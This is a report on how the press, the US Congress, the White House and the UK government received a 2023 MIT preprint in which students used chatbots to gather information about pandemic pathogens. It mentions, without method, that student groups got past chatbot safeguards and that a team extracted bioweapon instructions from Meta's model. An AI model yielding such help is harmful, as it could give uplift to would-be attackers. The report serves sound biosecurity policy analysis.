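# How the press and policymakers received the 2023 MIT study of chatbots and pandemic pathogens

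## What did the study do, and how did the press report it?

In June 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and three co-authors posted a short paper titled *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* It describes one class session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The paper is a preprint, made public without peer review. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. "Dual-use" knowledge or technology, which includes much of virology, can be used for both good and harm.

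When the preprint appeared, GPT-4 was three months old and was OpenAI's strongest public model. Few people outside the AI companies had tried to find out what such a model would tell a novice about biological weapons, and the preprint gave reporters a simple story on the subject. Within two weeks, Science, Axios, Business Insider and Vox had covered the preprint.

### The classroom exercise

The session was part of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Nine to twelve students took part, in three groups of three or four. They had one hour and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and FreedomGPT. FreedomGPT was an open-weight model, meaning its trained parameters were public, so anyone could run it, modify it and remove its safeguards.

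The hour-long exercise produced only text. The chatbots proposed four potential pandemic pathogens, all already described in the scientific literature. They explained in outline how a laboratory can make a virus from synthetic DNA, and they pointed the students to published methods and commercial services. Some of the chatbots had safeguards meant to block such questions, but all three groups got past them, one without much trickery.

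The students could also use ordinary search engines, and nobody kept detailed records of the session. There was also no control group attempting the same task without the AI system. Researchers need one to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss these matters with novices, but no evidence that the novices learned more than Google alone would have taught them in the same hour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33* noted in 2024 that the study had drawn criticism for this.

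Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, conceived the study and drafted the text with help from GPT-4. Soice, the first author, and the journalist Michael Specter supervised the session. Specter has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 1998 and, according to SynBioBeta's *Michael Specter*, is a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab. His connection with Esvelt predates the class by years. He profiled Esvelt in the New Yorker story "Rewriting the Code of Life", which PBS interviewed him about. In a later PBS interview, the host, Walter Isaacson, mentioned that the two were now teaching together at MIT. It is unusual for a science journalist to help run an exercise devised by someone he has profiled, and readers of the coverage would have had no way of knowing about the arrangement. It was not improper, since Specter openly signed the paper as an author.

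### The claim and its limits

The central claim is a forecast that LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once somebody has credibly identified such agents, even to novices who have barely worked in a laboratory. The authors worry that once scientists establish which viruses could start a pandemic, chatbots will help spread that knowledge to everyone else. Esvelt had a similar worry before ChatGPT existed. He wrote a 2022 paper about preparing for a future in which thousands of people can release new pandemics.

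The study makes three recommendations based on its forecast. Outside evaluators should test LLMs before release. Developers should remove hazardous material, above all a small set of virology papers, from their training data. DNA synthesis screening should become universal, so that companies that make DNA to order always check both the order and the customer. The same checks would cover DNA used by contract laboratories and automated "cloud" laboratories.

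The authors also call their evidence a "qualitative classroom exercise" and concede that the chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. The abstract omits both limitations, describing only what the chatbots supplied in an hour and what LLMs will make accessible. A reporter who read only the abstract would have seen the alarming claims without these caveats, which probably explains some of the overstatement in the press.

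### The coverage in June

The AI safety community noticed the paper first. The Center for AI Safety led its *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, dated 13 June, with the study and a historical comparison. The newsletter said that a century ago no single person could have destroyed humanity, that nuclear weapons then gave a few governments that power, and that AI and biotechnology might now give it to many more people. It said existing models could give non-experts "detailed instructions" for creating pandemic pathogens but also, somewhat inconsistently, that the researchers "clearly state" that current models could not supply the full set of instructions.

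Robert Service covered the paper for Science in the middle of the month. MIT News, in its log of the university's press coverage, summarized the article as Esvelt warning that AI could help a malicious person with no science background "design and order a virus capable of unleashing a pandemic". Service also spoke to Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological risks, who wanted "better controls at all the chokepoints".

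Axios published *Another AI threat* on 16 June. The article was about bioterrorism in general and used the class as its news peg. Its coverage was mixed. Axios listed all three recommendations almost verbatim and quoted Esvelt on why he opposes publishing the complete genomes of new viruses. It warned readers that designing a virus on a screen differs from engineering one in a laboratory and then releasing it. It also reported that many leaders in the life sciences regarded the AI threat as a distraction from the ordinary failures of the COVID years, such as unequal access to vaccines.

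Axios also made two mistakes. The minor one was calling the participants "undergraduate students", which makes them sound slightly less experienced. The abstract calls them "non-scientist students" and gives no level of study. The more serious one was reporting that the chatbots "even provided information not commonly known among experts", a claim the preprint doesn't make. The authors argued that chatbots pass expert knowledge to people who lack it. A chatbot that told experts something new would be far more dangerous, and a class of non-scientists without detailed records could hardly have shown that one existed. The MIT News entry for the Axios story repeated both errors, describing "an undergraduate class" and information "not commonly known among experts", so anyone who checked the story on the university's website would have found it confirmed.

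Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) appeared within a day and credited Axios. The word "new" in the headline is wrong, because the chatbots named pathogens that virologists already knew, such as smallpox, the article's own example. The opening sentence makes the same mistake by describing chatbots as "helping design viruses". Readers who saw only the headline would have wrongly concluded that students had invented pathogens, but the full article gives a fair account. It reports that the researchers did not think chatbots could yet help someone without expertise carry out a biological attack, and that the study found the safeguards easy to evade.

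Vox followed by 22 June with the most thoughtful of the June pieces, *How AI Like ChatGPT Could Be Used To Launch the Next Pandemic* (Piper, 2023). Its subject is obscurity as a form of protection, and its opening barely mentions the study. Piper argues that search engines make it moderately hard to learn how to kill many people, and that chatbots might undo that. She quotes the key sentence of the abstract, repeats Yassif's remark from Science, and argues for universal screening and for removing dangerous papers from training data. She also cautions that, "so far", ChatGPT's instructions were "probably far too incomplete" to let someone who is not a virologist succeed.

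Like Axios, Piper calls the students "undergraduates". A more interesting problem is that her argument depends on comparing chatbots with search engines, which the exercise could not do because the students had both. She may well be right that a patient, chatty assistant lowers a barrier that Google left in place, but the class illustrates that idea without measuring it.

### From The Decoder to Roll Call

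The Decoder, a news site devoted to AI, published an undated report that covers the paper in detail under a careless headline. *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* lists the chatbots, explains how the groups got round the safeguards, quotes two long passages from the paper and sets out all three recommendations, including the suggestion that outside testing should apply to new models at least as large as GPT-3. But the headline presents a forecast as already true and attributes it to the study ("study finds"), and the report never mentions that the chatbots could not yet do what the headline announced. It also credits the study to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", although it places the class itself at MIT. Most likely, somebody mistook Cambridge, Massachusetts, where MIT has its campus, for the English university.

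The fullest account came from Science|Business, a European outlet that covers research policy, between July and the British AI summit in November. It was the only one of these outlets to print the abstract's concluding forecast with its condition intact, and it immediately followed the quotation with reasons for doubt. The chatbots had left out key steps, and some of the pathogens they suggested, such as the 1918 influenza, might not cause mass disease today because many people now have some immunity. Science|Business also found people who disagreed with the authors, which the June articles had mostly not done. Its one slip was to call Esvelt the "lead author", which usually means the first author listed, in this case Soice. The article also mentions that two US senators had by then cited the study in a request to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

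On 12 September, Roll Call, a Washington newspaper that covers Congress, published the year's least accurate press account of the study. The article, which survives as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, opens by saying that students with no scientific background "showed they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in ...". The students collected information about known viruses but did not design an outbreak, and no one tested whether any of the chatbots' answers would have worked. The researchers thought that the chatbots could not yet guide a novice through the work.

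Roll Call then called the paper "a study the students wrote", but Esvelt drafted it with GPT-4's help. The mistake matters because readers will weigh a paper by an MIT biologist with long-held views on pandemic risk differently from a report by startled students. The article also said the students learned to "reverse engineer" pathogens, apparently a garbled version of reverse genetics, the standard technique for making a virus from its genetic sequence. It quoted two of the paper's most alarming sentences but neither of its stated limits. It also left out all three recommendations, which is strange for an article about what lawmakers might do.

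### Who got the credit

The coverage comes to seven pieces, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter but not Science. None names Soice, the paper's first author and one of the two people who supervised the session. Three name Esvelt (Axios, Piper and Science|Business), and all seven name MIT. Esvelt is the only researcher MIT names in its notice of the Science article. For the Vox article, MIT News credited "Prof. Kevin Esvelt and his students".

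The press usually treats a junior first author and a well-known senior one this way, and Esvelt had conceived the study and was willing to talk. Still, it shaped the story. Axios presented the findings alongside his proposal for a pandemic test ban treaty, which made a small classroom exercise seem somewhat weightier by linking it to a much larger argument he had been making for years. Specter's name is missing from all seven as well. The coverage also leaves out that the students had search engines and that there was no control group, the two facts about the method that a sceptical reader would most have wanted.

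### The sceptics of 2023

The doubters whom reporters did quote focused on laboratory skills more than on the design of the exercise. Nazish Jeffery, who works on the bioeconomy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Science|Business that "an average person does not have the necessary lab knowhow" to turn an AI's suggestions into something real, and that acquiring it takes several years. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biological design, thought that chatbots were still "some way off" enabling anyone to start a pandemic. He was concerned about scientists with doctorates who could use a chatbot to move into a neighbouring field, not about high school students.

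In November, Matsakis (2023) covered the same objection at greater length in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Semafor article that does not mention the MIT study. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She found that every stage of such a programme needed different specialists, whose skill came from handling fragile material and was hard to write down. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can predict how a pathogen will behave once it is among people. Matsakis concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that LLMs raised the risk, particularly compared with a search engine.

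This objection weakens the preprint's forecast more than its claims about 2023, since the authors had already granted that the chatbots fell short. If what people lack is laboratory practice, then better text from better chatbots will not make pandemic agents "widely accessible", whatever scientists publish. The authors had a partial answer, that a person without the skill can pay a contract laboratory that has it, and this is why they wanted screening to reach such laboratories. The class did not test whether that would work for a novice.

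The historical example raised at the time can support either side. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, although it had the right protocols and a virologist with a doctorate. Jeffery's side can cite this as proof that instructions are not enough. But Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford biosecurity researcher whose work Science|Business described, speculated that an AI laboratory assistant might have supplied what the cult lacked. Some people with more direct experience of the models had also become more worried. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm, Gryphon Scientific, had spent over 150 hours probing Anthropic's chatbot Claude for harmful biological information, told Matsakis that LLMs were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. Anthropic declined to discuss the findings further, so outsiders could not check what had impressed him.

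The story kept growing despite the objection about laboratory skill. In June 2024, a year after the preprint, the Federal Times opinion piece *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024) said that in just an hour the participants had "learned how to procure and synthesize deadly pathogens like smallpox". Its next paragraph cites the view of Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, that AI could not yet replace training in biological research.

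## How was the study used in the US Congress?

The preprint reached the Senate sixteen days after it went online. Senators used it in three documents in 2023: a letter, a press release and the opening statement of a hearing. Other senators and witnesses raised the same fear that year without mentioning the study.

### The Markey-Peters letter

On 22 June 2023, Democratic senators Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to assess the harms of generative AI. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2023) has five pages and 30 footnotes. Most of it concerns more familiar harms: scammers who clone a relative's voice, fake pornographic images of real women, a helpline chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders, data centres' use of electricity and water, and poor working conditions for the people who label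 training data.

The senators mention biological weapons once, in half a sentence on the third page, which says that AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons". Footnote 25 gives three sources for this. The first is an article in The Verge about AI software that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons, the second is a paper by Daniil Boiko and colleagues on language models that carry out scientific research by themselves, and the third is the preprint. The first two are mainly about chemistry, so the biological half of the claim depends largely on the preprint. The preprint is adequate support, because "could help" is more cautious than most of that month's headlines and the senators attributed nothing more specific to the class.

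The letter ends with 13 questions, none of them about biology. The last is about risks from increasingly powerful AI, "up to human extinction". Question 6 is about how people get round a model's safeguards, which all three groups of students had managed to do, but the senators didn't connect the question to the study. Science|Business correctly reported that two senators had cited the study in their request, though its readers may not have realized that the citation was the last item in a footnote. The senators would very probably have asked the same 13 questions without the study.

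### GAO's response

GAO responded in stages over more than two years. Its October 2024 report to Peters and Markey, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train and test their models. Several developers said they test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. GAO acknowledged that it did not evaluate whether the companies' safety practices work. It also noted that attackers can get past safeguards without advanced programming knowledge by wording their requests well. The report doesn't cite the preprint.

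In April 2025, GAO published the instalment closest to the senators' last question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. Its summary lists five risks and challenges for people and society. One is unsafe systems, and the summary gives "the enabling of malicious behavior" as an example of what they might do. It does not mention biological weapons. GAO said that definitive statements about these risks are difficult because the technology changes quickly and private developers do not disclose some key technical information. Its policy options were also general, such as encouraging companies to use existing AI frameworks or leaving current policy unchanged.

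Markey welcomed the report mainly for its coverage of AI's environmental effects, and he linked it to the 2023 letter. He said AI's environmental benefits and harms had a "Dickensian quality" (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*, 2025). Another report to the two senators, which GAO (2025) issued in July, covered federal agencies' own use of generative AI. Congress got its technology assessment, but the half-sentence that rested on the preprint had little visible effect on it.

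### The Markey-Budd bills

Four weeks after the letter, Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills on AI and biological weapons. The first was the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), it would have required the federal Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which prepares for health emergencies, to assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The agency would also have had to act on its findings, for example by including them in the national strategy for health emergencies. Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

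The second bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (S. 2346), would have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons.

Markey's announcement of 18 July doesn't mention the MIT study (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). It refers to "increasing warnings" that AI might let malicious people design dangerous weapons "with limited technical knowledge". The preprint makes a similar argument, but by July several other people were making it too.

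The background section of Senator Budd's press release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, cites the MIT study and one other paper as evidence of the danger, and gets a basic fact wrong about each. It dates a Nature Machine Intelligence paper on AI-designed chemical weapons to 2019, but the well-known paper on that subject, which The Verge's headline was based on, appeared in 2022. It also says that students at MIT "conducted" the MIT study, when they were its participants. Roll Call made much the same mistake about the students in September.

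Budd's office also wrote that the study "found" that chatbots can help people without laboratory training "develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats". The release leaves out the authors' concession that chatbots could not yet do this reliably. The phrase "highlighted as pandemic threats" does make clear that the viruses were already known, which Business Insider's headline got wrong. The section concludes more mildly that the two papers "suggest that there is a potential" for such misuse.

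This release is the best evidence linking the study to legislation, but it is weak. It shows that somebody in Budd's office thought the study would help promote the bills to reporters, but not that the study prompted anyone to draft them. The bills asked only for an assessment and a strategy, and adopted none of the study's three recommendations.

That modesty probably helped the risk assessment bill win support. Its endorsers included the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Federation of American Scientists. Nazish Jeffery, who doubted that an average person could use a chatbot's suggestions in a laboratory, worked at the federation. Her doubts were consistent with its endorsement, since someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has as good a reason to want it measured as someone who fears it.

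The bills made little progress. The Congressional Research Service file on S. 2399, updated in August 2024, lists no action after the bill's introduction. The strategy bill did not pass either, and Budd and Markey introduced it again. Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons* covered the new version. The article is undated, but its reference to a recent scare over the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suggests it is from early 2025, when the chatbots the class had used were about two years old. It repeats Budd's account of the research almost phrase by phrase, including the 2019 date and the "study conducted by students", and so repeats the mistakes in the 2023 press release.

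### Manchin's opening statement

The most prominent use of the study came on 7 September 2023, at a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee hearing on AI and the Department of Energy (*Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, opened the hearing. His prepared text, *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (Manchin, 2023), spends a few pages on supercomputers and the national laboratories, then turns to the risks of AI, starting with the MIT class.

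Manchin listed what the chatbots had told the students, in nearly the same words and order as the abstract. He called the participants "non-scientist students", the abstract's term, which was more accurate than most press descriptions. One of his few changes was to turn "in one hour" into "in just one hour". He gave the paper's title but not its authors, and asked for unanimous consent to enter it into the record. The reply was "Without objection", according to Rev's transcript of the session, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. This all took about a minute.

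Manchin summarized the abstract fairly, but his summary repeated its faults as an account of the study, and his next remarks made them worse. He did not mention that the students also had search engines, that there was no control group, or that the authors thought the chatbots still fell short. He went on to say that "until now" the common person had lacked the resources and know-how to launch such threats, which suggests that the common person now has them, though the authors had only forecast this. His next sentence was more careful and spoke only of AI that "risks eliminating" much of the expertise an attacker needs.

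The whole paper went into the hearing record, including the limits Manchin had left out. Senators routinely add articles and letters to these records, and colleagues rarely object, so its inclusion did not mean that the committee endorsed it.

Manchin used the study as a reason to worry about AI, but his speech included none of its recommendations, and his own proposals did not depend on it. He wanted the Department of Energy to plan more strategically for AI, other agencies to use its computers and expertise, and Congress to build on existing programmes rather than create new ones elsewhere. He spent much more time on competition with China than on pandemics. John Barrasso, the senior Republican, then spoke about political bias in ChatGPT and the theft of American research. David Turk, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, followed him and included "bio threats" in a long list of dangers that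 AI might make easier, and said his department could help test models for them. The American Institute of Physics's report on the hearing, *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*, focused on the department's role.

### Anthropic's unpublished tests

On 25 July, six weeks before Manchin spoke, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a more detailed warning that had no obvious link to the MIT study. He relied on a study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. He named no published paper on biology in his spoken testimony, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

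He told the subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. He asked for mandatory safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, which was also the preprint's first recommendation.

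Anthropic's study was, in principle, better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise. Six months of work by specialists should reveal more than an hour with a class of non-scientists, and Amodei at least addressed whether a chatbot offers anything that a search engine doesn't. But Anthropic had not published the work, so senators had to decide whether to trust Amodei's statement that the government officials his company briefed had all found the results "disquieting". The MIT preprint was much weaker evidence, but anyone could read it and identify its flaws.

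Amodei also told senators that the models of 2023 were not yet capable enough, a caveat that Manchin later omitted. It made little impression on the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony. In his opening remarks, he said that several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and added that "it may be shorter".

### The hearing of 19 September

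Nobody mentioned the MIT study when a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee discussed threats from new technology on 19 September, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Maggie Hassan, who chaired the session, used a different example. She said a researcher had told senators the week before that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon.

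Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, went further than the preprint in his written statement to the subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He said existing models could already help non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, from conception to "implementation", but he cited no study for this. Two of his six proposals would have tightened checks on DNA synthesis, and a third would have required independent assessment of the most powerful models before release. These three proposals cover much of what the MIT authors wanted, but the ideas were common among biosecurity specialists, so the overlap doesn't show that he got them from the preprint.

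When Hassan asked about the danger, Alstott was less definite. He said that there was a risk and that researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND was running an experiment that compared how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. The teams without AI served as a control group, which the MIT class lacked. The experiment was unfinished, and Alstott declined to discuss interim results.

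Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed with Alstott about chatbots. He told a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that other measures probably deserved higher priority. Unlike the objection about laboratory skill, his argument applies however skilled the user is, because a chatbot doesn't change much by supplying information that is already easy to get. It applies especially to the MIT exercise, in which the chatbots pointed students to published methods. One of the measures Murdick preferred was DNA screening, which Alstott and the preprint also supported, so the disagreement over chatbots mattered more for rules on AI companies than for rules on companies that make DNA.

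### Titus asks for a baseline

Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California who had led biotechnology policy at the Department of Defense, gave the clearest statement of what was missing. On 6 December he took part in one of the AI Insight Forums, which the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held for senators and outside experts. In his written statement, Titus (2023) did not cite the MIT study, but he described its central weakness as a problem for the whole field.

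Titus had spoken to many people who were testing whether AI could help with biological weapons. Every assessment he had seen indicated that language models could bring together information useful to an attacker. Each time, he asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet and how much the model added to the existing risk. To his knowledge, nobody had yet made that comparison. Anthropic may have made some version of it, since Amodei had claimed that parts of the necessary knowledge were not on Google, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

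He still wanted policymakers to establish ways to measure how much AI adds to the existing risk. He also supported better screening of DNA orders and saw the Markey-Budd legislation as a chance to bring economists, doctors and ethicists into the assessment. He warned senators about a doomsday scenario that he thought people rarely discussed, in which fear leads governments to restrict AI in biology and patients die because new drugs come too late.

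## Did the study shape the Biden executive order or the UK AI Safety Summit?

Within five months of the preprint's appearance, the US and British governments had both addressed AI and biological weapons in major documents. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. The order has no visible connection to the study, although Esvelt had helped with a separate demonstration that reached the White House in spring 2023. The British government cited the study once, in a footnote.

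### What the order required

The executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, had a wide range of uses, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

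Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, they also had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. As an interim rule, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly 300 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

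The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help people make such weapons and to recommend rules. It gave the Department of Defense 120 days to hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity, including the risks of training models on government-held pathogen data. It required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models for biological threats, work that its deputy secretary had offered to help with at Manchin's hearing.

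The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework encouraging DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Agencies that fund biological research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

### How closely it matched the study

The order's DNA provisions were the closest to what the study recommended, but narrower. The authors wanted universal screening, whereas the order required it through research grants, which left out buyers without federal money. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Murdick directed, thought this would cover most biological research but miss a lone attacker with no grant, and said universal screening would need a law.

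The order's testing rules partly matched what Soice and colleagues had proposed. They wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. The order required companies to share test results with the government, but not to bring in outside evaluators or wait for approval. The requirement also applied only to models above a threshold so high that GPT-4, the strongest model used in the MIT class, probably fell below it.

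The order's safety provisions do not include the remaining recommendation, that developers remove hazardous papers from training data. The authors estimated that this would mean dropping under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The closest provision directed agencies to review their own datasets for information that could help someone build weapons, including by training an AI system on it. That might have kept some new government data out of future models, but it would not have affected virology papers already published in journals.

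Even the close match on DNA screening is poor evidence of influence, because the idea was old. The study described the importance of universal screening as "well-known since 2006". The Department of Health and Human Services had issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and CSET noted that experts had been recommending screening for nearly two decades. Safety testing also had many other advocates, including Amodei, who had asked senators for it in July.

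Removing training data was the most distinctive of the three ideas, so finding it in the order would have been much better evidence of the study's influence. Its absence doesn't rule out influence, because the drafters could have read the preprint and decided that the idea was impractical or beyond the president's powers. The order's biology provisions cite no research, but that is also weak evidence against influence, since executive orders seldom cite any.

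### What officials have said

There is little public information about what influenced the White House. Varanasi (2024), citing an interview that Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, gave to Wired, reported that Biden first tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, when he and Prabhakar asked it to explain a legal case, among other tasks. That helps explain his interest in AI but not why the order covers biology.

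In an interview quoted by AlterNet, Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now advises Anthropic, said the administration had been "very alert" to what AI could do in biology, and cited the "long section on bio" in the order as proof. In the quoted remarks, he did not explain where that concern came from. Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to Semafor. Such warnings were common by then, so hers could have come from many sources.

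### The box of test tubes

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing, to brief officials on how chatbots could help terrorists. He brought a box of a dozen test tubes containing the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen that might be able to cause a pandemic. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, was testing Claude for Anthropic at the time.

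Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with this scene. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a sceptical post on a chemistry blog, includes a longer extract. In it, Claude suggested the pathogen, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his findings, and he turned to Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different account. In it, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, got accurate instructions, including which materials to buy, and packed the pieces in a box, which an unnamed colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. The MIT Media Lab has reposted this passage. The colleague was almost certainly Casagrande. The two accounts differ on which chatbot was used, and perhaps Esvelt and Casagrande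 used both. Claude is more consistent with Casagrande's work for Anthropic, while the Times probably got its version from Esvelt, whom it interviewed at length.

This demonstration is easy to confuse with the classroom exercise, because both date from 2023 and involve Esvelt, chatbots and pandemic pathogens. The Times article doesn't mention the class, so a reader who vaguely remembered "the MIT study" could mistake the box for it. In the class, non-scientists spent an hour collecting text, while the box shown to a room of government officials held real material that a professional biologist had bought. The demonstration was also a weaker test of what a novice could do, since Esvelt already knew how to judge the chatbot's answers and had the support of a university laboratory.

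"God it's easy to fool non-scientists", the blogger Chemjobber wrote, and suggested that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant. That is too dismissive, since the right synthetic DNA is a real step towards a virus. But the larger point was right, and officials without a scientific background may well have found the box more convincing than they should have. The tubes showed that an expert could buy the ingredients, but not that the chatbot had made much difference, and the contents were not infectious without skilled laboratory work.

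Casagrande had better evidence than the box, and he described it at a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). His team had written several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack and put each one to the models at least ten times. The models made frequent mistakes and sometimes invented answers, but got almost every question right at least some of the time. Versions simulating the models of several months to a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that if he had run the tests a year earlier, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

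He also gave early results from the RAND experiment that Alstott had declined to discuss in September. Teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. The experiment used few teams, and Casagrande said that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison. These results became public five weeks after the order. He did not mention the White House briefing or the MIT class in his statement.

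If Esvelt influenced the order at all, he more likely did so through the box than the preprint. Officials saw the box in person months before Biden signed the order, and it vividly illustrated the need to screen DNA orders. But this is only a plausible story without evidence that those officials, or people they talked to, changed the text because of what they saw.

### After January 2025

The Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote the screening framework in 2024, and CSET described the funding condition attached to it as the first federal screening requirement. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records the rescission and says that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, resemble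 those in Biden's.

In May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that the replacement still had not appeared a year after that deadline. A White House official told the newspaper that the Biden policy had been inadequate and that the administration was strengthening it. Former officials blamed staff cuts for the delay. They said that up to 30 people worked on biological security in Biden's White House, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time.

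The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. These details come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by Science. Esvelt, quoted there, welcomed the policy as a start but found some of the wording vague. He also regretted that it binds only federally funded researchers and hoped it would push companies to screen everyone.

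The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the same complaint in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and wants Congress to extend the rules to all buyers. More than three years after the preprint, the recommendation with the most support has advanced furthest, but screening is still not universal. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes screening's political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for formal rules and a series of biosecurity incidents.

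### The British summit

When the British government announced the summit's aims at the start of September 2023, its example of a dangerous AI capability was the spread of access to information that could undermine biosecurity. This was close to the main risk described in the preprint, which had been public for three months. It was also close to Amodei's concern, and the government cited no source for its example.

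The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration. The 28 countries that endorsed it, including the United States and China, along with the European Union, said they were especially concerned about the risks of advanced AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration cites no studies and doesn't explain what might go wrong in biotechnology, so nobody can trace its wording to the MIT study or to any other research.

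The UK government cited the preprint in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper it published shortly before the summit. It used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. *Frontier AI* says that, according to "studies", AI systems "may provide instruction" on acquiring biological and chemical materials, and footnote 195 cites only the preprint for this claim. This stretches the source a little, since the preprint is a single study and the students had asked about viruses, not chemicals. The claim is otherwise accurate, and "may provide instruction" is milder than most of what the press had written.

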